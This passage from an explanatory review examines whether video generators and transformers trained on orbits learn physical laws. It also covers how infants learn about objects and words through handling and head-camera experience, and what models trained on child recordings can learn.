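Between 1.0 and 4.0, the store is never wrong by more than 0.25, and adding more videos in that range would shrink the error further. You therefore can't work out which program you have from accurate predictions on familiar cases. You can by testing a ball at 6.0, where the store will be wrong by 2.0 however many slower balls it contains. New sizes and new combinations of familiar objects work as tests for the same reason. Physics-IQ can't show whether commercial generators learn general laws or reuse familiar examples, because outsiders don't know how closely the training videos resembled the test scenes.

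### Balls at new speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on simulated videos. The videos showed a ball rolling at a constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell under gravity. The training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million videos, and the main models had 22 million to 310 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

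Each generator got three frames, which is enough to work out a ball's speed, and produced the rest of a 32-frame video. Software then located the balls and calculated the error as the average of |v − v̂| over all balls and frames, where v is the velocity in the generated video and v̂ is the true one. These are results for the rolling ball:

| | Velocity error |
|---|---|
| Real videos (error of the measuring software) | 0.010 |
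| Smallest model, 30,000 videos, familiar range | 0.022 |
| 310-million-parameter model, 3 million videos, familiar range | 0.012 |
| Same model and videos, outside the familiar range | 0.427 |

Inside the training range, the larger model was almost as accurate as the software could measure. Outside it, the error was about 35 times as large, even though a rolling ball just keeps going. More data didn't reliably help. Outside the range, a medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 when trained on 30,000 videos, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

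The researchers also left gaps within the range of training speeds. A model trained only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 tended to speed up or slow down balls in between until they resembled one of the two groups. With a narrower gap, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly. So the generators did more than copy the nearest video, since they could fill in between examples that were close enough together, but they couldn't extend the pattern beyond the training range.

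### Which examples the models matched

Kang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models were imitating particular training videos. They trained a model on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested it on slower balls, which it tended to speed up. When they added mirrored copies of the training videos, so that some balls moved left, the model occasionally made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames. The researchers suggest that a mirrored video was the closest match. But a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to any in the mirrored videos, so the model must have been matching something else as well.

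To find out which features mattered most, researchers trained models on videos in which two features always went together. In one case, all the balls were red and all the squares were blue. When given the opening frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it turned red squares into red balls. In all 1,400 tests, it kept the colour and changed the shape to match the training videos. Repeating this with other pairs of features gave an order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape.

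No training video showed an object changing shape, so a model that had learned that objects keep their shape would have kept the blue ball round. The model also gave priority to colour, whereas psychologists find that infants react to changes of pattern at a younger age than to changes of colour.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The generators did much better when the objects were familiar and only the combination was new. Kang and colleagues tested this in a simulator where objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit each other. Every scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing and asked people to mark generated videos that looked physically wrong.

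| Combinations in training | Videos in training | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the table can't separate the effects of quantity and variety. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong, so model size mattered too. In a simpler test, a model trained on videos where either a square or a ball moved could generate videos of both moving at once. A model can therefore generate many new scenes by reusing familiar examples, provided that the pieces of those scenes are in its training data.

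These were small models, trained in 2024 on simple two-dimensional scenes. Commercial generators train on far more varied video, so their training data has fewer gaps and this kind of failure is harder to find.

### Ellipses and forces

Planets allow a sharper test because physicists know two different ways to predict them. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. With the star at the centre of the coordinates, the planet's distance r in direction θ is

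r = p / (1 + e cos(θ − ω))

where p sets the size of the ellipse, e how elongated it is, and ω which way it points. Three exact past positions are enough to find these three numbers. You can then draw the rest of the orbit, and use the planet's earlier progress to work out when it will reach each point, without knowing anything about forces.

Isaac Newton's method uses the star's pull instead. If x is the planet's position, Δt a short interval and a the acceleration towards the star, then approximately

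x_{t+1} = 2x_t − x_{t−1} + a Δt², where a has size GM / r²

The first two terms continue the planet in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the star. G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass. If GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, the pull shifts the planet by 0.04 at a distance of 1 and by 0.01 at a distance of 2, because doubling the distance quarters the force. Someone can continue an ellipse without knowing this, but needs it to predict what would happen if, say, the star suddenly became twice as heavy.

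In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of knowledge a network acquires by predicting orbits. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its forecasts were excellent. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

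They then trained the network further on new tasks, with little data for each. A network that works with masses, distances and velocities should learn simple functions of these quantities from a few examples and extend them sensibly to new cases. But across 100 such tasks, the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

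One of the new tasks was to predict the force on a planet. The researchers trained the network on forces from about 9,000 systems and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions on others. They did this for five random samples of the predictions:

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
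| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^{m₂})) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The network hadn't recovered the inverse-square law. Vafa and colleagues say that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same trained network, so the formulas may differ because the network's predictions didn't follow any simple formula and the software fitted the errors in them.

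A planet's path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the force depends on, so the researchers included two force values from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong formula, m₁ / e^r.

A network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello nearly always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that a network can predict moves well by learning only as much about the board as those predictions require.

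Something similar can happen with systems that act. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that learn to control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When one system had to plan using only its internal predictions, rewards for the version that had learned from images dropped sharply on the pole and pendulum tasks.

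### Did the test erase the physics?

Testing a network by training it further has a drawback, because the training changes the network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is why the orbit network appeared to know so little. They trained a network of the same size on orbits, froze it, and used a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. They compared this with other methods on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits:

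| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the planets' coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Further training of the last layer | 0.65 |
| Further training of the whole network | 0.05 |

After the whole network had trained on forces, its activity contained less information about speed and distance. The researchers attribute this to the narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. That could explain the poor results when Vafa and colleagues used only our solar system, but in their larger test the stars' masses varied.

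Further training can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues found little readable information about energy in a network that predicted simulated supernovae badly, but after further training, its correlation with energy reached 0.71.

The probe result is good evidence that the orbit network contained information related to force, but not that the network used a force to predict the next position. With a correlation of 0.91, the probe accounted for at most 83% of the variation in force, whereas Newton's law would account for all of it. People mostly use such networks by training them further. If that training erases the information, the network can't apply it to the new task, and Vafa and colleagues wanted to measure whether it could.

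### Making a network more like Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different design would lead the same kind of network to learn about forces. They found that one obstacle was the way the orbit network received positions. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for nearby values. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal map.

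Rounding also hides the pull of gravity. Each symbol covered about 0.014 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). In a week, the shorter of the two intervals in the data, gravity bends the Earth's path by roughly that much and Neptune's by about 900 times less. A network that receives rounded positions can hardly detect the force from a few consecutive steps, so a long history of positions is more informative.

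Liu and colleagues therefore used exact coordinates. Small errors then built up until predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew away, which they fixed by adding noise to the past positions during training. Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for forces and for the measurements of the ellipse. The table gives the R² of the best probes, where 1 is perfect:

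| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given a long history of positions, it mainly represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's method, but when it was given only two positions, it represented the force, as in Newton's. Networks with longer histories made better predictions, so training for accuracy does not favor Newton's method when a network can use Kepler's.

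The force result is less surprising than it sounds, because two positions don't determine an ellipse. To predict the next position from only two, a network must add the effect of gravity to straight-line motion. All the orbits also shared the same value of GM, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would work better in truly new situations.

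Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the rounded positions and added physics to the training. In one version, the network also had to estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14. Some of the benefit came from extra information, because calculating angular momentum requires masses and velocities. When the networks trained with and without this task both received masses and velocities as inputs, the error was 0.14 with the task and 0.23 without it, and the network trained with the task did better in only three of the five runs.

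The network still didn't predict forces reliably, even when its forecasts improved. The researchers trained several versions on 25 force values per orbit and measured how closely the predicted forces aligned with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The ordinary network averaged 0.34 and the best version 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without retraining, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. A network can get the direction right without learning the inverse-square law, since the force always points at the star.

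### Writing the law down as code

A model that writes a simulation can put the equations into a program, so it doesn't have to rediscover how liquids or solid objects move. Kovačič and Ellis (2026), in *MPMWorlds*, compared this approach with generating video directly. They made about 96,000 ten-second simulated two-dimensional videos of liquids, snow, sand, bouncing solids and moving machinery. One model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, took in the first 2.5 seconds and wrote a program to simulate the scene. The other, based on the video generator LongCat, generated the continuation directly as video. Both models trained on 10,000 examples.

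The code-writing model produced 15 programs for each scene, and software kept the one that best reproduced the opening. This took about as long as generating one video. In some tests, both models also got a full written description of the scene:

| | Code, video only | Generator, video only | Code, with description | Generator, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true scene (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
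| Error in the amount of motion | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Videos with abrupt false changes | 28% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| Loss of visible objects | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The video generator was better at putting things in the right place, but its objects often faded or changed abruptly. Objects in a running simulation rarely vanish, because the program keeps track of them. The code-writing model mainly struggled to work out the set-up from the video, such as where an obstacle was or what something was made of. The description helped this model much more than it helped the generator.

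Kovačič and Ellis warn that the test may favour code because simulation programs produced all the videos. The code-writing model also still depends on familiar examples. Both models did better on modified versions of training scenes than on entirely new ones, and the code-writing model gained more from familiarity. It can write down a general law and still choose the wrong law for an unfamiliar scene.

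### People don't follow Newton's laws either

According to the survey *World Models*, video generators capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but don't treat physical laws as hard constraints. You could say the same of people. Kang and colleagues point out that scientists needed centuries to formulate Newton's laws of motion, while a child can predict everyday events by combining pieces of past experience.

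People's expectations also contain systematic errors. In 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. Many drew a path that went on curving, although the ball would travel straight once it left the tube.

One influential theory can account for many such errors even if people have a general model of physics. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people run rough simulations in their heads, like the physics engine of a video game. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, you would imagine it a few times with the blocks in slightly different positions and see how often it collapses. A computer model built on this idea closely matched people's judgments of towers, including some of their mistakes.

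But Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found an error in *Broken Physics* (2020) that is hard to explain this way. Participants watched videos of physical scenes and judged how likely one event was, or how likely that event and a second one were to both happen. They consistently rated the pair as more likely than the single event. If you imagine a scene ten times and a ball hits a block in six of them, the ball can hit the block and knock it over in at most six. Someone who was counting imagined outcomes shouldn't keep making this mistake, so people may sometimes judge by what seems typical of such scenes.

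A network's failure to recover Newton's law is therefore poor evidence that it lacks intuitive physics, since most people would fail the same test. The small video generators' mistakes are stronger evidence, because you don't need to know the law of inertia to expect that a slow ball will keep rolling the same way or that a blue ball won't turn into a square.

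## How do children learn about objects and words through their senses and actions?

From about five months old, infants don't only watch objects but also reach for them, turn them over and put them in their mouths, while people talk to them. Handling an object can help infants use features that they would otherwise ignore, and toddlers seem more likely to learn a toy's name if they hear it while holding the toy close. But children can often learn without any one of these experiences, so an experience that helps may not be necessary.

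### Handling two balls

Infants can tell red from green by about 4.5 months, but they are slow to use colour to keep track of objects. If a green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out, infants don't look longer than usual until about 11.5 months. In *Multisensory Exploration and Object Individuation in Infancy*, Wilcox, Woods and colleagues (2007) tested whether handling the balls would help slightly younger infants.

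Each ball was about 10 cm across. Some infants saw the event with a screen 30 cm wide, which could hide both balls at once, and others saw it with a screen 17 cm wide, which couldn't. (A hidden lift behind the screen made the trick possible.) An infant who uses the colours to work out that there are two balls should be surprised only by the narrow screen. These are the average looking times for infants aged 10.5 months, with eight infants in each group:

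| Before the test | Narrow screen | Wide screen |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the balls | 18.3 s | 19.5 s |
| A minute looking at and handling each ball | 29.4 s | 14.5 s |
| A minute looking at each ball, just out of reach | 20.9 s | 21.3 s |

Only the infants who had handled the balls looked longer at the narrow screen. Extra viewing time doesn't seem to explain this, because both groups had looked at the balls for about 52 seconds per trial in the sessions with usable recordings. Eight more infants handled the same ball twice, and they looked at the narrow-screen event for only 16.4 seconds. So handling a ball twice wasn't enough to make infants think there were two balls.

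Wilcox and colleagues suggest that touch helps because infants can both see and feel a ball's shape. Getting the same information from two senses may give them a stronger representation of the ball, to which they can then add its colour, which they can only see.

The groups were small, but the pattern appeared again when other infants got both balls at the same time. Infants aged 9.5 months didn't benefit, although they handled the balls for about as long. But in an earlier experiment that Wilcox and colleagues describe, 9.5-month-olds used colour to tell the balls apart after watching a green can pound a peg and a red can pour salt, without touching anything. Handling the balls therefore seems to help infants use colour to tell them apart about a month earlier than they otherwise would, and watching can help them do so even earlier.

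How much infants can handle objects depends on their physical skills. Infants start to sit up by themselves at around five or six months, which frees their hands (*Object exploration facilitates 4-month-olds' mental rotation performance*). Woods and Wilcox (2013) found that supporting infants' posture made them better at telling objects apart (*Posture Support Improves Object Individuation in Infants*).

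### Velcro mittens

Most three-month-olds can't yet pick things up. About twenty years ago, Amy Needham and colleagues gave infants of this age mittens covered in Velcro loops and toys covered in Velcro hooks, so that a toy stuck to any hand that touched it. After two weeks of this play, the infants seemed to reach better and pay more attention to objects.

Later studies have cast doubt on this. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed 17 follow-up studies and found the results on reaching and visual attention too mixed for firm conclusions, but found stronger evidence that the mittens help infants make sense of other people's actions. *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022) then tested 96 three-month-olds in Sweden, following a plan published in advance. Some infants trained with sticky mittens every day for two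 weeks, some only watched, and some had no training. Training with the mittens didn't improve reaching.

*Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* describes an experiment in which infants practised reaching for ten minutes a day over 14 days, some with sticky Velcro mittens and some with ordinary ones. Both groups improved, but only the infants in ordinary mittens did significantly better than infants who hadn't practised. If infants benefit from acting on objects at this age, the practice itself may matter more than picking something up.

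### Testing a toy that seemed to break the rules

Older infants use their hands to investigate objects. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), Stahl and Feigenson tested 110 infants aged 11 months in four experiments based on the looking-time studies of solidity, continuity and support.

In the first experiment, 40 infants saw a toy do something either possible or impossible. For example, a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall, and when the screen lifted, the ball was either in front of the wall or beyond it. Every infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome, so that those who saw the impossible one didn't get a longer look. The experimenter then moved the toy up and down while it appeared to squeak. Later, the squeak played while that toy and a new one moved together, and the researchers measured whether infants turned towards the toy that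 had squeaked before.

Infants learned to connect the toy with its sound only if the toy had just seemed to do something impossible. This was a large effect, with the outcome they saw accounting for about 23% of the variation in their learning scores after allowing for the type of event. Two further experiments tested whether impossible events just make infants more alert. Infants didn't turn to the toy when the experimenter played an unfamiliar sound at the test, and they didn't learn the sound of a different toy that squeaked after the impossible event. So the improvement was specific to the toy involved in the impossible event.

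In the last experiment, 40 infants could play with the toy for a minute. Those who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it stay in midair tended to drop it. Each condition had only ten infants, and taken separately, the evidence for banging (p = 0.029) was a little stronger than for dropping (p = 0.056).

The infants seem to have been checking whether the toy was solid or would fall, but they could just have been copying what they had seen. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, first repeated the basic result with 46 infants, who explored a toy more if it had seemed to pass through a wall. Other infants saw the same event, and then the experimenter turned the wall around to reveal a large hole in it. These infants didn't show the extra interest in the toy, and a further experiment gave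 the same result. The longer the infants had looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy. Mere excitement or a wish to copy the event would not explain this well, because these infants had seen the same surprising event.

A video model like V-JEPA gets whatever clip comes next. If a ball in a video does something surprising, the model can't pick it up and bang it on the floor.

### Naming a toy at the right moment

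A toddler who hears "Look at the dax!" in a room full of toys has to work out which one is the dax. Yu and Smith (2012), in *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers*, thought this might be easier than it looks to an adult, because a toddler who picks up a toy and holds it close can see little else.

Researchers put small cameras on the heads of six parents and their toddlers, who were 18.5 months old on average. Each pair sat at a white table and played with nine unfamiliar toys, three at a time. The parents knew the toys' invented names but didn't know that the researchers would test the children on them. Afterwards, an experimenter asked for each toy twice, each time offering a choice of three. The researchers counted a name as learned if the child looked at the right toy both times. The toddlers learned 5.5 of the nine names on average, while guessing would have produced about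 one.

A single toy dominated the view in more than 60% of the frames from the toddlers' cameras, compared with 12% from the parents' cameras. When a toy was especially large in the toddler's view, the toddler was holding it 52% of the time and the parent 20% of the time.

When parents named a toy, it filled 6.3% of the child's view on average if the child went on to learn the name, compared with about 4% if the child didn't. The cameras had a wide view, so a toy that filled even 5% of the picture looked very large. The toy had usually stood out in the child's view for about three seconds before the parent named it, so parents seem to have been following the child's interest rather than directing it.

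Hearing a name more often didn't help. Parents said the learned names about 4.5 times each and the unlearned ones about 6.5 times, perhaps because they kept trying to interest the child in toys the child didn't care about.

This suggests another explanation for the main result. A toddler who likes a toy may hold it close and be more likely to remember its name, without the close view causing the learning. Yu and Smith acknowledge that their data are correlational. *A bottom-up view of toddler word learning* (Pereira, Smith and Yu, 2013) also found that toddlers learned names when they had a clear view of one object, but the parents again chose when to say the names.

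Researchers can test the effect of touch more directly by deciding in advance which objects the learner can handle. In one experiment in *Touch to learn*, each participant could see and touch one new object but only see another, then learned a name for each. The study as a whole concludes that input from several senses supports word learning.

Ratings of words also suggest that handling objects matters for word learning. In The Sector's *Why children learn how to say 'spoon' before 'sky'*, the psychologists Emiko Muraki and Penny Pexman describe asking parents how easily a child can physically interact with what each word refers to. Children tended to learn highly rated words earlier, even after the researchers accounted for how common the words were. In *Development of Embodied Word Meanings*, Inkster, Wellsby and colleagues (2016) used similar ratings in a study where 54 children aged six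 and seven repeated words they heard. Their response speed varied with the words' ratings, so the connection between handling and words seems to last well beyond toddlerhood.

But parents also talk about a spoon differently from the sky. A parent has many reasons to say "spoon" while the child is looking at one, such as asking the child to stop throwing it. The ratings therefore can't separate the effect of touching an object from the effect of how parents talk about it.

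### How a child might learn "cup"

Seeing an object often, such as a cup at every meal, may itself prepare an infant to learn its name. Neuroscience News' *Babies' First Words Can Be Predicted Based On Visual Attention* (2016) describes a study of head-camera video from 147 mealtimes, involving only eight infants aged 8.5 to 10.5 months. According to AudiologyOnline, the researchers think that the few objects that appear most often stand out from the cluttered scenes, and that their names become infants' first words.

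By handling the cup, the infant learns that it is hard, has a hollow that fingers fit into, and gets heavier when someone fills it. These properties are difficult to see. Touch also gives information about what is inside. *To have and to hold* points out that milk and glue look very similar but feel different. After a child has felt both, small differences in how they look may become easier to notice.

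The infant can also act on the cup and see what happens. Tipping it spills the milk, and pushing it off the table makes a noise and brings a parent. Turning it shows that the side with the handle and the side without one belong to the same object. A video might also show a cup turning or falling, but with a real cup the infant decides when that happens.

Meanwhile, the parent says "Do you want your cup?" just before handing it over, and "Careful, your cup!" just before the milk hits the floor. *Navigating Knowledge* similarly notes that infants are likely to hear the word "ball" while they are reaching for one and finding out what it's like. Children therefore hear the word when they can see the object up close, know how it feels and have a good idea of what will happen next.

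### Where the figure of 92,000 years comes from

Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, use evidence from several fields to propose a constructivist framework for language learning, in which children build up a language from what they experience. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics announced the work's online publication in *Brains over Bots* (2025), which says that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn, not how much information they get. Children learn actively, with all their senses and in the company of other people. As their abilities grow, what they can learn from also changes. For example, an infant who starts to crawl can reach more toys, which gives a parent more things to name.

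The announcement also says that a human who learned language at the same rate as ChatGPT would need 92,000 years. It doesn't show the calculation, but you can get the same result from figures in Frank (2023), *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT grew out of, trained on about 500 billion tokens. Spreading these over 92,000 years gives

500,000,000,000 ÷ 92,000 ≈ 5.4 million tokens a year

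Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, or 1.2 million to 12 million a year, so 5.4 million a year is well within the range. At that rate, a child would take roughly 92,000 years to hear as much language as GPT-3 trained on.

The number of years depends heavily on the assumptions. A child who hears 12 million words a year would take about 42,000 years, and one who hears 1.2 million would take about 417,000. These figures treat each token as a word, but many tokens are only parts of words, so the true times would be somewhat shorter. Frank also mentions a report of a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which a child who hears 5.4 million words a year would take about 670,000 years to hear.

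AI systems need more language than children do, not more time. A computer can process 500 billion tokens far faster than any child could hear them. Some news reports get this backwards. *Children’s brains learn language in ways AI can’t imitate, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, says that a machine would need 92,000 years to match a child's pace.

Comparing children and language models by word count isn't quite fair to AI, because it leaves out everything the child saw and felt while hearing the words. GPT-3 also learned from far more varied material than any child hears, and researchers usually give language models harder questions than they give children. Frank warns that some of the apparent gap may come from these differences in testing. But he expects a gap to remain, because adults can pass most of the tests that language models take, and even a well-read 20-year-old has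 heard or read only about 400 million words.

Frank suggests three reasons why people need less language than language models do. Evolution may have given infants a head start, as the core knowledge hypothesis holds. Children also connect words to what they see, hear and touch, and they learn from people who respond to them and often simplify what they say. Rowland and colleagues emphasize the senses, action and social life in their framework, though they also assume a brain that is ready for language. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors contributes. Comparing children with GPT-3 can't separate their effects because children and GPT-3 differ in all of these ways at once.

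### Can children learn without seeing or handling things?

Some expectations about objects develop too early to depend on skilled handling. Infants seem to expect objects to be solid at about 2.5 months, before they can reliably reach for things. Handling might improve these expectations later.

Children also learn words for things they can't touch, such as "moon" and "thunderstorm". Muraki and Pexman give the example of "sky", which children learn later than "spoon".

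Blind children provide a stronger test, because they never get the clear close-up view that accompanied learning in Yu and Smith's experiment. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared parents' reports of the words said by 40 blind children, aged 7 months to nearly 5 years, with reports for thousands of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though the delay varied a lot. The two groups said very similar kinds of words, with similar proportions of nouns, verbs and words for concrete things. So blindness seems to delay early vocabulary without greatly changing what is in it.

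Blind children can learn words about seeing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a young blind girl who took "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back. She had worked out this meaning from how people used the word and from what she could do herself.

There is less evidence about children with limited movement, and it's harder to interpret. Many children with cerebral palsy have trouble with language, but the brain injury that affects their movement can also affect language directly. Spinal muscular atrophy is more informative because it mainly affects the nerves that control muscles. Sieratzki and Woll (2002) found no language delay in children with this disease and described their language development as precocious. Children can also learn to understand speech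 without being able to speak. In 1962, Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to talk but had learned to understand English.

Each of these children had at least some of the kinds of experience that Rowland and colleagues describe. A blind child can feel a cup, hear it hit the floor and talk to a parent who knows what the child is holding. A child with weak muscles can watch other people use the cup and ask for it by name. Their success shows that one kind of experience can often make up for another, but not that a learner could do without all of them, as a model trained only on text has to.

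## What can a model learn from a child's own sights and sounds?

A fairly simple network trained on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head learned to match a few dozen nouns with pictures. Other networks trained on similar recordings have learned to predict what happens in the next fraction of a second when a hand pushes an object. There is no good evidence yet that any model has learned object permanence this way.

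### Recording what children see and hear

Most of this research uses one of three collections of recordings. Children wore small head cameras for SAYCam and BabyView, while the First 1,000 Days project put cameras and microphones in families' homes.

| Collection | Children | Amount of recording |
|---|---|---|
| SAYCam | 3, aged 6 to 32 months | About 470 hours |
| BabyView | 34 at home, mostly under 3, plus a preschool | 868 hours |
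| First 1,000 Days | 17, from around birth | About 1.18 million hours |

The last figure counts every device separately. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical 11.9 hours of recording a day over a median of 944 days, or about 11,000 hours per home. That is still far more than a head camera can collect, but a camera on the kitchen wall doesn't show what the child was looking at.

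### Matching words with pictures

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of the time the child was awake. The researchers paired each of 37,500 transcribed utterances with frames from the same moment.

One network turned a frame into a list of numbers, and another turned an utterance into a list of the same length. The image network had already trained on the child's video without any words. Training then made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and less alike when they didn't. For frame i, the error is

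−log [ exp(v_i · u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · u_j / τ) ]

v_i is the list for the frame, u_i is the list for its own utterance, and the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch. The dot stands for how similar two lists are, and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and its similarity is 0.5 to "Want the ball?", 0.3 to "Time for your bath" and 0.2 to "Up the stairs". If τ is 0.07, the fraction in brackets is about 0.93, so the error is small. A second formula starts from the utterance instead and compares it with all the frames.

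Many of the pairs are useless, because parents often talk about things that aren't in view. But if "ball" comes up often enough when a ball is in view, and less often when one isn't, a model can still learn to link the word to the object.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures and checked which picture it matched most closely to the word. One version tested 22 words with frames from the child's own surroundings. Another used pictures of 64 kinds of object, each on a white background.

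| Model | Child's surroundings | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images and texts from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

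Mixing up which words went with which frames lowered the model's score to about chance, so the model was learning from what people said at the time. It scored close to CLIP on frames from the child's surroundings, but this makes it look better than it is, because some of those frames are ambiguous and lower CLIP's score too. With clear pictures of single objects, CLIP made almost no mistakes, whereas the model trained on the child's recordings got more than half the trials right for only 16 of the 64 kinds of object.

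### The words it got wrong

The model did well on "car" and "crib" but badly on "hand". In this child's recordings, people mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing in sand, so the model connected "hand" with sand. It also had trouble with "toy", probably because toys look so different from one another.

Even some correct answers may have been based on an object's surroundings. Vong and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced the model's choice. For balls and cars, these parts usually showed the object, but for cats and paper they were sometimes elsewhere. A model can pass a four-picture test by learning what kind of scene a word goes with.

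Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American in *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* that how well the model learned each word doesn't match how quickly children learn it. Eva Portelance, who studies language with computer models, pointed out that the study covered only nouns for physical objects. Children also learn verbs, abstract words and how to put sentences together.

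Vong and colleagues list further differences between their model and a child. The model learned from still frames, which don't show what distinguishes "push" from "pull". It received written words with spaces between them, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. It also went through the same recordings many times. Finally, the model benefited from the child's choices, such as picking up an object and looking at it closely. Earlier research on toddlers had linked this behavior to learning a toy's name.

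### Other children, and speech without transcripts

A result from one child could depend on that family's habits. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used speech-recognition software to transcribe the recordings of all three SAYCam children, then trained separate models for each child. On a new test with 41 words, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%, where guessing would get 25%.

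The child whose recordings produced the lowest score often heard both parents discussing something unrelated to what the camera showed. When Vong and Lake used about three and a half times as much data from the first child as in the original study, the score on the 22 words rose only from 61.6% to 63.2%. The extra recordings probably contained more of the same rooms, objects and phrases.

Another model, trained on videos of this child that didn't overlap with the test videos, scored 57.1%. That was almost the same as a model trained on the videos the test frames came from, so the models weren't just remembering particular scenes.

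*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) pairs utterances with short video clips instead of still frames. However, it uses an existing video model to discard clips that don't match the words, which removes much of the confusion that a child has to cope with. Earlier models were also trained on the recordings repeatedly and in shuffled order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) works on learning from them as a continuous stream.

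Uri Hasson's team at Princeton, which runs the First 1,000 Days project, used no transcripts. According to N + 1's *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (2026), an article in Russian, the team trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children. An encoder divided the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and a decoder learned to predict the next pieces from the ones before. The models went through the recordings in order, one day at a time, and repeated each day's recordings before starting the next day's, to roughly imitate what sleep does for memory.

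The models needed about a year of recordings to learn to recognize the sounds of English, and then learned several thousand words. Their vocabulary growth closely matched that of real children. Models that got only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, and so did models that skipped the end-of-day review, even when they had heard plenty of speech.

This is impressive, but it's different from matching words with pictures. A model trained only on speech can learn that "cup" is a word and which words tend to come near it, but it can't learn which object in the kitchen is the cup.

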